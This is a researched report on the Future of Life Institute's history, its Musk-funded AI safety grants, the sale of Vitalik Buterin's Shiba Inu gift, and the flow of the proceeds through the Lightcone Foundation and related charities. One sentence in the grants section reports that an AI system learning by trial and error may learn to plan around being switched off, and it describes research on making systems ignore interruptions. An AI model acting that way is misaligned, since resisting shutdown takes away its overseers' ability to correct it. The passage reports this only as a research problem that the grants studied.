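# The Future of Life Institute's grantmaking after Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift, and its stance against an AGI race

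## What was the Future of Life Institute before 2021?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US charity that makes grants and campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, above all artificial intelligence. Five people founded it in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI researcher now at Google DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher at Tufts University. Tegmark was its president throughout 2014–2020.

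Before 2021, FLI was much smaller than it later became. Volunteers did a large part of the work, and its income never reached $3.5 million in a year. Most people who have heard of FLI know it for two later events. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave it cryptocurrency that it sold for several hundred million dollars, and in March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems.

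The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes its mission in its *2022 Annual Report* (2023) as steering transformative technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks. In its early years it divided its work very unequally among AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and biotechnology got the least. According to its *2015 A Year in Review*, FLI held a meeting in April 2015 with the geneticist George Church and others, and endorsed a statement by a group of scientists on the creation of potential pandemic pathogens. In 2020 FLI gave a $100,000 prize to William Foege and, posthumously, Viktor Zhdanov for their part in eradicating smallpox.

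FLI's work on nuclear weapons was mostly campaigning. In 2016 it helped persuade the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to pull a $1 billion pension fund out of companies that make nuclear weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017). In 2017 it gathered signatures from more than 3,700 scientists supporting the United Nations treaty that bans these weapons. It also campaigned against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. It made *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of cheap killer drones, in 2017, and in 2018 it collected a pledge from 244 organisations and 3,187 people not to take part in building such weapons.

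By FLI's own count, AI research made up 89% of its spending in 2015, 84% in 2016, 61% in 2017 and 75% in 2018.

### Income and spending

The best record of FLI's size is its tax returns. US charities file a public return, Form 990, every year, listing their income, spending, assets and officers' pay (very small charities may file a shorter version). *Future Of Life Institute*, a page in ProPublica's database of these returns, has the figures back to the first year.

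| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $201,329 | $22,410 | $178,919 |
| 2015 | $2,107,287 | $1,704,686 | $581,519 |
| 2016 | $3,291,262 | $2,713,185 | $1,159,596 |
| 2017 | $2,305,931 | $1,952,106 | $1,513,421 |
| 2018 | $2,720,278 | $2,991,793 | $1,241,906 |
| 2019 | $2,383,219 | $1,278,585 | $2,346,541 |
| 2020 | $482,479 | $468,809 | $2,360,211 |

Over the seven years, FLI took in about $13.5 million, nearly all of it donations, and spent about $11.1 million. Spending was highest in 2016 and 2018, when it paid grants to researchers. In 2020 income fell to $482,479, the lowest since the founding year, though FLI still had about $2.4 million.

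FLI's returns show no salaries or wages up to 2020. It did have some staff, whom it presumably paid as contractors. In 2016 it described an unpaid board, volunteers and "a very small group of full-time employees", and its report for 2018 pictures a core team of six. Form 990 also has a column for pay that officers receive from a related organisation, meaning a separate legal body that shares directors with the charity or that the same people control. That column shows zero for every officer up to 2020, but it contains all of Tegmark's pay in the returns for 2023 and 2024.

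In its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told donors that it had spent $2.9 million in 2015, but its tax return for that year shows $1.7 million. The most likely reason is the donor-advised fund in which FLI kept grant money at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A contributor to such a fund gives money to a sponsoring charity, which becomes the money's legal owner, and then recommends grants for the charity to pay out. The grant tables in FLI's 2015 report have a column headed "Amount Recommended". Any grant the foundation paid on FLI's advice would count in FLI's description of its work but not appear on its own tax return. The two sets of figures roughly agree for 2016 to 2018.

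### The grants that Elon Musk paid for

FLI's grantmaking began at a 79-person conference on the future of AI that it held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Tallinn alone paid for the event. FLI published an open letter there calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, then pledged $10 million for such research. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Musk advised, announced that most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015).

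FLI distributed the money through an open call, or request for proposals (RFP), in which the funder names a subject, researchers submit competing proposals, and reviewers judge them. In a direct grant, the funder chooses an organisation and pays it without a competition. FLI's direct grants to organisations are usually called institutional grants.

About 300 researchers and groups applied for a total of $105 million. On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winners. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that the awards totalled about $7 million, with $4 million of the programme left for later. FLI's annual report gives the total as $7.1 million, but the individual grants it lists add up to $6.7 million.

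FLI listed 29 of the 37 lead researchers who won grants under a university. Most of the others worked at small nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies how to keep very advanced AI under control. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for an AI strategy and policy research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would share. Four more grants paid for conferences and teaching. The other 32 funded research projects and averaged about $149,000. They ranged from $20,000 for Kaj Sotala, whose project was on teaching human values to AI systems, to $342,727 for Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

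Most of the 32 projects were technical. Russell and Owain Evans, for instance, worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by observing what they do. Because people are forgetful and inconsistent, their behaviour is a poor guide to their aims, so Evans's team tried to build those failings into the model. A system that learns by trial and error may also learn to plan around being switched off. Stuart Armstrong, on Bostrom's grant, and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind proposed a way to make it disregard such interruptions when it learns. Outside computer science, Heather Roff received $136,918 to study human control over weapons, and Michael Webb received $76,318 to study the economics of a transition to AI.

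The second round was smaller and focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, rather than on AI in general. In its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited researchers at academic and other nonprofit institutions to propose projects of up to three years. FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records 181 applicant teams, requests for $47 million, and ten grants totaling $2 million, all led by university researchers. FLI (2018) described both rounds as part of Musk's original pledge, and together they used roughly $8 million of the $10 million.

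Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker created by the funder Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 to Musk's money for the first round so that FLI could accept more of the good proposals than its planned $6 million allowed. It then gave FLI direct grants for general costs, and lists five up to 2020: $100,000, $100,000, $250,000, $100,000 and $176,000, or $726,000 in all. If the last one arrived in full in 2020, it made up more than a third of FLI's income that year. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support*, which explains the first of the five, praises FLI's past work but also notes "some reservations about FLI's current plans".

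Other donors in those years included Tallinn, the investor Matt Wage, the writer Sam Harris, Alexander Tamas and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on risks to humanity's survival. FLI counted 103 donations in 2015 and 160 in 2017, but few were large, and in 2016 only eight donors gave $5,000 or more. Tallinn was both a donor and one of the five directors. FLI responds on its *Finances* page that he takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other four. The same page credits Musk with the seed money for the grants programme and lists his company SpaceXAI among the AI developers whose donations FLI now refuses.

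### What FLI had said about competition in AI

An AGI race is a competition between companies or states, above all the United States and China, to build AGI first. FLI later campaigned against such a race, but its early publications mostly used the word "race", which came up often, for other things. In an interview carried by Carrier Management (2015), Tegmark used it for a contest between the growing power of technology and people's growing wisdom in managing it. In the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), he warned of a new nuclear arms race between the United States, Russia and North Korea. FLI's objection to arms races came out of its work on weapons.

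The Future of Life Institute first formally addressed competition between AI developers in its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 short rules that came out of a conference in Asilomar, California, that January. Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The rule applies to teams, does not mention states, and assumes that the teams will go on building. It calls for cooperation on standards out of concern that rivals who fear losing will skimp on safety. It does not call for slowing down, so a laboratory could follow it and still try to be first.

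Principle 18 is titled "AI Arms Race", but its single sentence covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Principle 23, on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is worded most like FLI's later position. It allows superintelligence to be developed only in the service of widely shared moral ideals and "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". A government that wanted superintelligence to dominate its rivals would plainly break that rule, but one that raced to build it first and promised to share the benefits might claim to be following it. None of the 23 principles mentions China.

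The drafting process helps explain why the principles are so mild. FLI's staff condensed earlier proposals into a list, surveyed the attendees, had small groups rewrite the text at the conference, and then polled everyone on each version. FLI kept only the principles that at least 90% of attendees supported. The 146 attendees included Musk, Larry Page of Google and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and a rule against building AGI, or building it quickly, would have had little chance of approval. The text is therefore better evidence of what AI researchers and executives could agree on in 2017 than of what FLI's founders privately thought. Tegmark believed the principles had "real teeth" because they openly named superintelligence and existential risk, where the 2015 letter had been vague. But they had no means of enforcement, and people at DeepMind and OpenAI could sign them without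 changing their plans. The California legislature endorsed them unanimously in August 2018.

FLI treated the subject as unsettled. In 2017 it ran a series of articles on the principles, with titles such as "Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?" and "Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?" It ended its piece on Race Avoidance by asking readers for their views, including on trade secrets (Future of Life Institute, 2017).

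A little of the grant money also went to work on AI races and governance. In 2018 The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747, about a ninth of the round, for "Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race", a project on what would make competing developers keep to a safety agreement. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, received $276,000 for a programme on AI governance. Both grants paid for academic research, not campaigning. Dafoe also spoke at FLI's next conference in Puerto Rico, in January 2019. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI 2019* shows that the session on strategy and coordination included a talk by Brian Tse of Oxford on "a global community of shared future in AGI". None of the 47 project titles across the two Musk rounds mentions China or a limit on how powerful an AI system may become.

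## How did a gift of Shiba Inu tokens become about half a billion dollars?

At the end of 2020, FLI had about $2.4 million. A year later it had $537.1 million, and almost all of the increase came from Buterin's gift of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a cryptocurrency whose developers had sent it to him without asking. FLI sold the tokens for far more than Buterin had thought possible, but for much less than they had been worth at market price.

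### How Buterin got the tokens and gave them away

Shiba Inu is a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that starts as a joke and whose price depends mostly on how much attention it gets. Its anonymous creator, who uses the name Ryoshi, launched it in August 2020 as a parody of another meme coin, Dogecoin. Ryoshi sent half of the total supply, about 500 trillion tokens, to Buterin. Anyone who knows a cryptocurrency wallet's address can send tokens to it, and the owner cannot refuse them.

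Ryoshi did this for publicity. He wrote that Shiba would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin did not sell (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*). The developers could advertise that a founder of Ethereum owned half of their coin, and half of the supply stayed off the market while he kept it. The trader Eric Wall told the crypto news site DL News that many projects send Buterin tokens in the hope that any response from him will make them look legitimate (*Vitalik's $1bn crypto maze*). Buterin usually sold such tokens quickly, but the developers had sent these to his "cold" wallet, which he kept off the internet for safety, and getting tokens out of it was slow.

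In the spring of 2021 the price of SHIB soared, and Buterin, who expected the bubble to burst, hurried to get rid of his holding. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026) retells the story from a post that Buterin published in March 2026. He phoned his stepmother in Canada and had her read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet, then added it to another 78-digit number in his backpack. The sum was presumably the wallet's private key, the secret number that authorises transfers. A thief who finds only one part of a key split this way cannot use it. According to DL News, he also bought a $200 laptop to set up a new wallet, and moved his other cryptocurrency there first, an estimated $1.3 billion.

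He then disposed of the tokens in several steps:

- He sold some SHIB for ether, Ethereum's own currency, and gave $50 million to GiveWell.
- On 12 May 2021 he gave 50.7 trillion tokens, worth $1.02 billion at the quoted price, to CryptoRelief. Sandeep Nailwal, who runs the blockchain company Polygon, had started this fund in April to pay for oxygen and other supplies during India's wave of Covid-19.
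- On 16 May he "burned" more than 410 trillion tokens, or 90% of what he had left, by sending them to an address from which nobody can retrieve them. CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens* (2021) put their quoted value at $6.7 billion.
- He kept the last 10% for a charity that he had not yet chosen. In a note attached to a transaction, he wrote that it should share CryptoRelief's aim of preventing large-scale loss of life "but with a more long-term orientation".

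That charity was almost certainly FLI. If the 410 trillion tokens he burned were 90% of his remaining SHIB, the other 10% came to about 45.6 trillion, worth roughly $744 million at the price quoted that day. FLI reported $665.9 million in noncash gifts for 2021, which fits a transfer soon afterwards at a slightly lower price.

CryptoRelief and FLI received nearly equal shares, each about a twentieth of all the SHIB in existence. Together they got about a fifth of the tokens that Ryoshi had sent Buterin. In a 2026 post, Buterin said that after selling some tokens he gave half of the remainder to each organization. The reports of that post leave out the tokens he burned, so a reader could easily conclude that each recipient got nearly a quarter of all SHIB.

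Buterin chose FLI partly because of a roadmap it had shown him. The roadmap covered the main risks from biotechnology, nuclear weapons and AI, as well as what he called "pro-peace and pro-epistemics initiatives" (epistemics means how people work out what is true).

### Why the quoted value was misleading

The quoted value of a holding is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, which is what somebody paid for a small quantity. A large seller soon runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept lower offers. In a thin market, where there are few buyers for the amount on sale, the seller can receive far less than the quoted value.

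Suppose a token last sold for $1.00, and the only offers to buy it are these:

| Offer price | Tokens wanted | Money from filling the offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 100 | $100 |
| $0.80 | 100 | $80 |
| $0.60 | 100 | $60 |
| $0.40 | 100 | $40 |
| $0.20 | 100 | $20 |

Someone owns 500 tokens with a quoted value of $500. If she sells them all at once, she gets $300 and the price falls to $0.20. She may do better by selling 100 a week. If enough new buyers arrive that the best offer falls by only $0.10 each week, she gets $400, but buyers may lose interest before she has finished.

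Some exchanges have no list of offers. Buterin had sold earlier unwanted tokens on Uniswap, where, in its original design, people trade against a shared pool of two currencies and a formula sets the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. If the pool holds *T* tokens and *D* dollars, someone who sells *s* tokens receives *D* × *s* / (*T* + *s*) dollars, ignoring fees. The quoted value of those tokens is *D* × *s* / *T*, so the seller gets a fraction *T* / (*T* + *s*) of it. Someone who sells nine times as many tokens as the pool contains gets a tenth of their quoted value, and no sale, however large, can bring in more than *D* dollars.

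Buterin thought about SHIB in much the same way. "After you sell $1 million worth you're gonna crash it," he said on a podcast in June 2021, adding that he would just give the tokens to these groups and hope they did good things with them. In 2026 he recalled having expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million, or 1.5% to 4% of the gift's quoted value. His 2021 remark makes this recollection believable, although people sometimes misremember their old forecasts.

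At first he seemed to be right. McGregor and colleagues reported the next day that the price of SHIB had fallen by 33% after he announced the gift to CryptoRelief. Kris Marszalek, who ran the exchange Crypto.com, told them that the market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion tokens and that the fund should sell slowly. But Buterin had underestimated how many new buyers would turn up over the following weeks.

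### Who sold the tokens

Wintermute, a British trading firm, offered to sell CryptoRelief's tokens at cost. Its chief executive, Evgeny Gaevoy, saw the job as a chance to test the firm's trading algorithms, and thought it could recover about half of the quoted value at best. Wintermute sold the tokens in several batches, on conventional exchanges and decentralised ones such as Uniswap. DL News saw a receipt showing that Wintermute passed on $463,898,925 in USDC, a cryptocurrency whose issuer keeps its price at one dollar. That was about 45% of the $1.02 billion.

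FLI's sale is harder to trace. Neither Malwa nor CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* names a firm or an exchange that handled it. FLI must have sold gradually, or through someone who did, because a single sale of 45 trillion tokens would have raised only a small part of what FLI received.

In both cases the money came from people who were buying SHIB, many of them small investors hoping the price would keep rising. Some existing holders were furious. One wrote to CryptoRelief's volunteers that more than 300,000 people had invested in Shiba and were watching their life savings melt. Wall worried that the gifts had made a worthless coin look respectable and would lead people to put even more money into it.

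### What the accounts say

FLI's tax return for 2021 is the best evidence of what the tokens raised. These are its main figures, from ProPublica:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of 2021 | $2,360,211 |
| Contributions | $670,530,459 |
| Loss on sales of assets | −$123,558,439 |
| Investment income | $2,559,652 |
| **Total revenue** | **$549,531,672** |
| Spending | −$16,065,773 |
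| Other changes in value | $1,237,357 |
| **Net assets at the end of 2021** | **$537,063,467** |

The contributions include $665,882,523 in noncash gifts, nearly all of it from Buterin, whose gift is usually put at $665.8 million. Other donors gave about $4.6 million in cash, more than FLI had taken in during any earlier year.

When a charity receives an asset, it records the asset's market value on that day as a contribution. If it later sells the asset for less, it records the difference as a loss. The return therefore includes both the quoted value of the tokens and a $123.6 million loss from selling them for less, which is not money that FLI paid to anyone. The "other changes" are the amount needed to make the totals agree, and most likely reflect a small rise in the value of assets that FLI had not sold by the end of the year.

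FLI spent little of the money in 2021. Of the $16.1 million it spent, $10 million went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where it had earlier kept a donor-advised fund. It also paid salaries for the first time, and had four employees.

In 2022 FLI reported a further loss of $90.0 million on sales. Its return does not identify what it sold, which may have been the last of the SHIB or investments bought with the proceeds that had since fallen in price. At the end of 2021 it held $413 million in cash, savings and securities, and another $123.9 million under "other assets", which may have included cryptocurrency. By the end of 2022 it held almost no cryptocurrency. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 list digital assets of $28,400 at that date.

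The same statements show FLI's investment losses for 2022 as $150.8 million, compared with $90.0 million on its Form 990. The two figures are compatible because a Form 990 counts a loss as negative revenue only if it comes from a sale, while a charity's own accounts also include falls in the value of things it has not sold. The other $60.8 million was probably a fall in the value of assets that FLI kept or gave away.

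FLI raised about $542 million from selling the tokens if only the 2021 loss came from SHIB, or about $452 million if all of the $90.0 million did too. Either figure is consistent with Buterin's recollection of roughly $500 million. In the table below, the number of tokens FLI received is estimated from the size of the burn, and the figures per million tokens assume the gift was entirely SHIB.

| | CryptoRelief | FLI |
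|---|---|---|
| Tokens received | 50.7 trillion | about 45.6 trillion |
| Quoted value when given | $1.02 billion | $665.9 million |
| Money raised | $463.9 million | $452 million to $542 million |
| Share of quoted value | 45% | 68% to 81% |
| Raised per million tokens | $9.15 | $9.90 to $11.90 |

FLI raised somewhere between 8% and 30% more per token than CryptoRelief. The gap appears much larger as a share of quoted value, mostly because the price had already dropped by the time FLI received its tokens, so their quoted value was closer to what buyers would pay.

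FLI and CryptoRelief together raised between $0.9 billion and $1 billion. Financial records show that FLI had $537.1 million at the end of 2021, and Wintermute's receipt covers another $463.9 million. In Malwa's account of the post, Buterin said that FLI alone raised roughly $500 million and that CryptoRelief raised a similar amount from its own half. CryptoPotato also gives the $500 million figure for FLI alone. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* (2026) wrongly gives nearly $500 million as the combined total. The "$1 billion AI policy war chest" in Malwa's headline is about twice what FLI got, because the other half went to a fund for medical relief.

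### An unconditional gift, and not an endowment

A gift is unconditional if the recipient is entitled to it at once, without having to meet a requirement first, and the donor has no right to take it back. An unconditional gift can still be restricted to a particular use, such as scholarships at a university. Buterin's gift seems to have had neither conditions nor restrictions. On its 2021 tax return, FLI classed all of its net assets as free of donor restrictions, according to Intellispect, a website that publishes data from charities' tax filings.

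The roadmap that helped persuade Buterin therefore did not bind FLI. FLI could change its plans without asking him, and he had no claim on the money when he later objected to how FLI was using it. CryptoRelief did send $100 million back to him in 2022, but it chose to do so. Nailwal's team thought Buterin could distribute the money faster because he was not an Indian citizen. He put it into Balvi, his own fund for research on Covid-19 and other pandemics.

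The $665.8 million was the quoted value of the tokens on the day Buterin gave them to FLI, which never had that much money. Nor was the gift an endowment, which is money that a charity keeps invested so that it can spend the returns each year, often because the donor insists on it. Buterin did not ask FLI to preserve any of the gift. By the end of 2022, FLI's net assets were down to $11.6 million, mainly because it had granted $372.7 million to other organisations.

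## Where did the money go, and who controls it?

About half of the $372.7 million that FLI granted in 2022 went to two new charities it had set up, the Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation. Almost all the rest went to recipients not named in the available lists of FLI's grants. Payments from Lightcone have been FLI's main source of funds since 2023. In 2022, four of FLI's five directors made up Lightcone's entire board.

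### The transfers of 2022

A US charity that gives an American organisation more than $5,000 in a year must name it in Schedule I of its Form 990 tax return. Kindora, a website that helps charities find funders, lists 21 grants worth $207.1 million from the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) returns for 2022 to 2024, but puts them all under 2025. Grantable, a similar site, counts four grants for 2023 and twelve for 2024, and reports that the total fell by 29.7% to $6.3 million. Those numbers fit Kindora's list if the other five grants date from 2022. FLI confirms one of the smaller grants in its annual report for that year, $1,113,685 to Wise Ancestors, a project to conserve biodiversity.

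With these dates and FLI's accounts, it is possible to follow most of the $537.1 million that FLI held when the year began.

| FLI in 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | $537,063,467 |
| Donations, dividends and interest | $4,379,412 |
| Investment losses | −$150,826,323 |
| FLI's own programmes and administration | −$6,329,533 |
| Grant to the Lightcone Foundation | −$162,587,667 |
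| Grant to the Future of Life Foundation | −$25,025,000 |
| Grant to the Improve the News Foundation | −$2,950,000 |
| Two other named grants | −$1,275,550 |
| Grants with no named recipient | −$180,871,303 |
| **Net assets at the end of the year** | **$11,577,503** |

The $180.9 million is more than Lightcone received, and who got it is unknown. The recipient's name may be missing because the money went abroad, since Form 990 requires charities to report the region and purpose of their foreign grants but not the names of the organisations that received them. Kindora's list may also be incomplete. If the recipient was an American organisation, it should be named in Schedule I of FLI's full return for 2022.

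FLI's annual report for 2022 does not mention the large transfers, in which FLI gave away more than two-thirds of its assets. It lists $4.4 million in spending for the year, in a table that covers only FLI's own activities, and describes five grants totalling $3.7 million as "a selection". It gives FLI's income as about $10,000, but FLI's accounts record $21,898 in donations and nearly $4.4 million in dividends and interest.

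### How the Lightcone Foundation works

The Lightcone Foundation is a grantmaking charity registered in Sparks, Nevada. It is unconnected to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum. According to its first tax return, reproduced on the charity tax-data website Siviq, the foundation received $162.6 million in 2022, all from related organisations. This matches FLI's grant to the dollar. About $112.6 million came as publicly traded securities and the rest apparently as cash.

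At the end of 2022 Lightcone held $147.7 million:

- $129.5 million in publicly traded securities
- $11.6 million in shares of privately held companies
- $6.5 million in hedge funds
- $100 in cash, and some minor assets

It had no employees and reported no costs except a single grant of $10 million.

Lightcone is legally a supporting organisation. US tax law treats many charities that depend on one or a few donors as private foundations, which face a minimum yearly payout, a tax on investment income and a near-total ban on financial dealings with insiders. A charity can avoid that status by formally supporting a public charity, on the theory that the public charity will oversee it. Lightcone is a "Type II" supporting organisation, which means that the same people control its board and the public charity's board.

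The charity that Lightcone supports is the Future of Life Foundation, which FLI also set up. According to Cause IQ, another charity data site, the foundation received $25,025,000 in contributions in 2022, exactly the amount of FLI's grant, and its officers were Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark. The foundation is meant to oversee Lightcone, but it got its money from the same source and had two of the same people in charge. The arrangement is legal but provides no outside supervision.

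FLI now has the same legal status as Lightcone. In the notes to its 2025 *Financial Statements*, FLI cites the section of the tax code on supporting organisations as the reason it is not a private foundation, and Grantable lists FLI's mission as "to support the Future of Life Foundation". Both FLI and Lightcone therefore formally exist to support a third, smaller charity, but most of Lightcone's money goes elsewhere. Lightcone disclosed these other grants on its tax return and explained that they serve a mission it shares with the Foundation.

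On its return, Lightcone also classes all its net assets as subject to donor restrictions, which is odd because FLI had held Buterin's money without any. Any restrictions must therefore have come with FLI's own transfer, and FLI's directors were on both sides of that transfer.

#### The donor-advised fund

In 2022, Lightcone granted $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where FLI had kept a donor-advised fund since its early years. Lightcone stated on its tax return that it set up such a fund there and "closely advises and monitors" how the money is distributed. Lightcone paid the community foundation another $10.75 million over 2023 and 2024. Including the $10 million FLI paid in 2021, the two organizations gave it $30.75 million.

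Money in a donor-advised fund is hard to follow. The community foundation that holds the fund reports the final grants on its tax return, mixed with grants from its many other funds, and the return doesn't show who recommended them. The law also sets no deadline for paying the money out. The public depends on FLI to disclose these grants. FLI's 2022 annual report lists grants under "Amount recommended", and three to American recipients don't match any grant on FLI's own tax return for that year: the University of Southern California ($170,000), the Foresight Institute ($1 million) and the University of California, Berkeley ($450,000). The donor-advised fund probably paid those grants.

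### FLI's grants and spending since 2021

The totals below come from FLI's 2021 tax return, as published by Intellispect, and from its accounts for later years, some of which are in the German parliament's lobbying register.

| Year | Grants | Other spending | Total spending | Received from Lightcone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13,521,246 | $2,544,527 | $16,065,773 | none |
| 2022 | $372,709,520 | $6,329,533 | $379,039,053 | none |
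| 2023 | $9,199,231 | $7,118,481 | $16,317,712 | $4,250,000 |
| 2024 | $7,262,618 | $10,136,433 | $17,399,051 | $21,050,000 |
| 2025 | $26,723,738 | $19,468,024 | $46,191,762 | $45,197,838 |

FLI first reported its 2023 grants as $9,856,990, but its *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 and 2023 give the lower figure in the table. The difference, about $657,760, is the amount those statements list for "contracts and awards", so FLI evidently moved those payments out of the grants column. The lower figure is the one to compare with 2024 and 2025, because FLI also reports contracts and awards separately for those years.

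Adding up these yearly totals would overstate how much FLI has given to outside causes. The $162.6 million that FLI gave Lightcone in 2022 counts as a grant in that year, and any part that Lightcone sends back counts again when FLI grants it to, say, a university. In 2023, FLI gave Lightcone another $6.5 million and received $4.25 million from it.

FLI's accounts record gifts of investments worth $4,250,000 in 2023 and $21,050,000 in 2024. Kindora lists Lightcone's grants to FLI in the same amounts but puts them under 2026, so its dates may be unreliable. In 2025 Lightcone gave $45.2 million, more than in the two previous years combined, and the auditors noted that one donor accounted for 99% of FLI's income. All other donors together gave $36,821 that year, down from $86,620 in 2024 and $624,714 in 2023.

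On its finances page, the Future of Life Institute describes 2025 differently, saying that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between its income and its spending. The term normally means money that a charity's board has chosen to invest for the long run and can spend at any time. But the gap in FLI's accounts was only about $805,000, and FLI held just $5.7 million in total assets at the end of the year. The statement makes more sense if FLI considers Lightcone's investments its endowment and does not count Lightcone's payments as income. However, Lightcone answered no on its 2022 return when asked whether it held an endowment, including one set aside by its own board.

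### How long the money could last

FLI's own assets would pay for about six weeks of spending at its 2025 rate, so its future depends on Lightcone. The best figure for Lightcone's wealth is the $174.4 million in assets that Kindora lists, apparently for the end of 2024. Lightcone had $147.7 million two years earlier, received $6.5 million from FLI in 2023 and gave away $46 million over 2023 and 2024. To reach $174.4 million, it would have needed about $66 million in investment gains or new gifts, which is possible because stock markets rose steeply in those two years.

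Imperigo's *Nonprofits & Foundations in Sparks, NV*, a directory of local charities, lists $78.7 million beside Lightcone's name, without a date or label. If that is a more recent total of its assets, Lightcone has much less left than the amount given above.

If a fund starts with *A*, pays out *P* each year and earns a yearly return of *r*, it lasts −ln(1 − *rA*/*P*) / ln(1 + *r*) years, or *A*/*P* years with no return. The estimates below use two values of *P*. The first is the $45.2 million that Lightcone gave FLI in 2025. The second adds $10.3 million, the average that Lightcone's other grantees together received per year in 2023 and 2024.

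| Starting assets | Paid out each year | Yearly return | Years until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $174.4 million | $45.2 million | 0% | 3.9 |
| $174.4 million | $45.2 million | 5% | 4.4 |
| $174.4 million | $55.5 million | 0% | 3.1 |
| $174.4 million | $55.5 million | 5% | 3.5 |
| $78.7 million | $55.5 million | 0% | 1.4 |

In the first four rows, the money would run out between early 2028 and the spring of 2029, counting from the end of 2024. These estimates assume that Lightcone receives no new gifts and keeps paying at its 2025 rate, more than double the 2024 rate. If Lightcone went back to giving FLI $21 million a year and its other grantees $10.3 million, $174.4 million would last more than five years even with no investment return.

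They also leave out whatever remains in the donor-advised fund, the Future of Life Foundation's own assets, and the $180.9 million from 2022 that has no named recipient. If all of that $180.9 million were still available to FLI, it would pay for another four years at $45.2 million a year. Without knowing who received it, people outside FLI can't tell whether the institute is a few years from running out of money.

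### Grants to organisations linked to FLI's directors

Several organisations that received money from FLI or Lightcone have ties to FLI's directors, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Recipient | From FLI, 2021–2024 | From Lightcone, 2023–2024 | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $169.1 million | | Its 2022 board was four of FLI's five directors |
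| Future of Life Foundation | $25.0 million | | Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark were its officers |
| Improve the News Foundation | $8.3 million | $8.0 million | Its officers do not appear in these records |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | none listed | $1.9 million | FLI lists it as a related organisation |
| Wise Ancestors | $1.3 million | | Aguirre was on its board by 2025 |

Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation are the clearest cases, since FLI described both as related organisations when it reported the grants. Together they received $194.1 million, half of what FLI granted from 2022 to 2024.

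The evidence of the Beneficial AI Foundation's tie to FLI is a note in FLI's accounts for 2025, which records that the foundation owed FLI $163,034 for payroll and other costs FLI had paid on its behalf. The same note lists the boards Aguirre sits on, and the foundation's is not among them, so the tie is probably through another director. The list includes Wise Ancestors, but the accounts do not give the date Aguirre joined its board. Most of Wise Ancestors' money, $1.1 million in 2022, went through another charity, the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance, to launch the project.

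Improve the News is the most important unsettled case because of the amount involved. FLI gave it money in 2021, 2022 and 2023 for "improved truth-finding tools" and to improve "the informational ecosystem", and Lightcone then gave it almost as much. People often associate it with Tegmark, but none of these filings names its officers, and FLI did not list it among the related organisations that owed FLI money in 2025. Improve the News received $16.3 million in four years. All the other named outside groups together received about $6.7 million directly from FLI in that time, not counting foreign recipients or payments into the donor-advised fund.

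FLI also shares costs with its related organisations. At the end of 2025 the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308, mostly or entirely for payroll and other bills that FLI had paid for it, and FLI owed the foundation $430,343 for consulting fees. Small balances like these are normal between sister charities, but they make it harder to tell from any one set of accounts what each organisation costs to run.

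### Directors, pay and conflicts of interest

FLI's directors are still its five founders, and all of them except Krakovna sat on Lightcone's board in 2022. Lightcone disclosed that its president, Tegmark, and its treasurer, Chita-Tegmark, have a family relationship. It counted only one of its four voting directors as independent, presumably Tallinn, since the other three were paid by FLI.

After the gift FLI began to pay some of its directors, as the returns on ProPublica show. The figures for Aguirre include benefits.

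| Director | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | $466,421 | $409,755 | $457,840 |
| Anthony Aguirre | $391,144 | $493,589 | $513,622 |
| Meia Chita-Tegmark | $91,827 | $27,077 | $0 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $0 | $0 | $0 |
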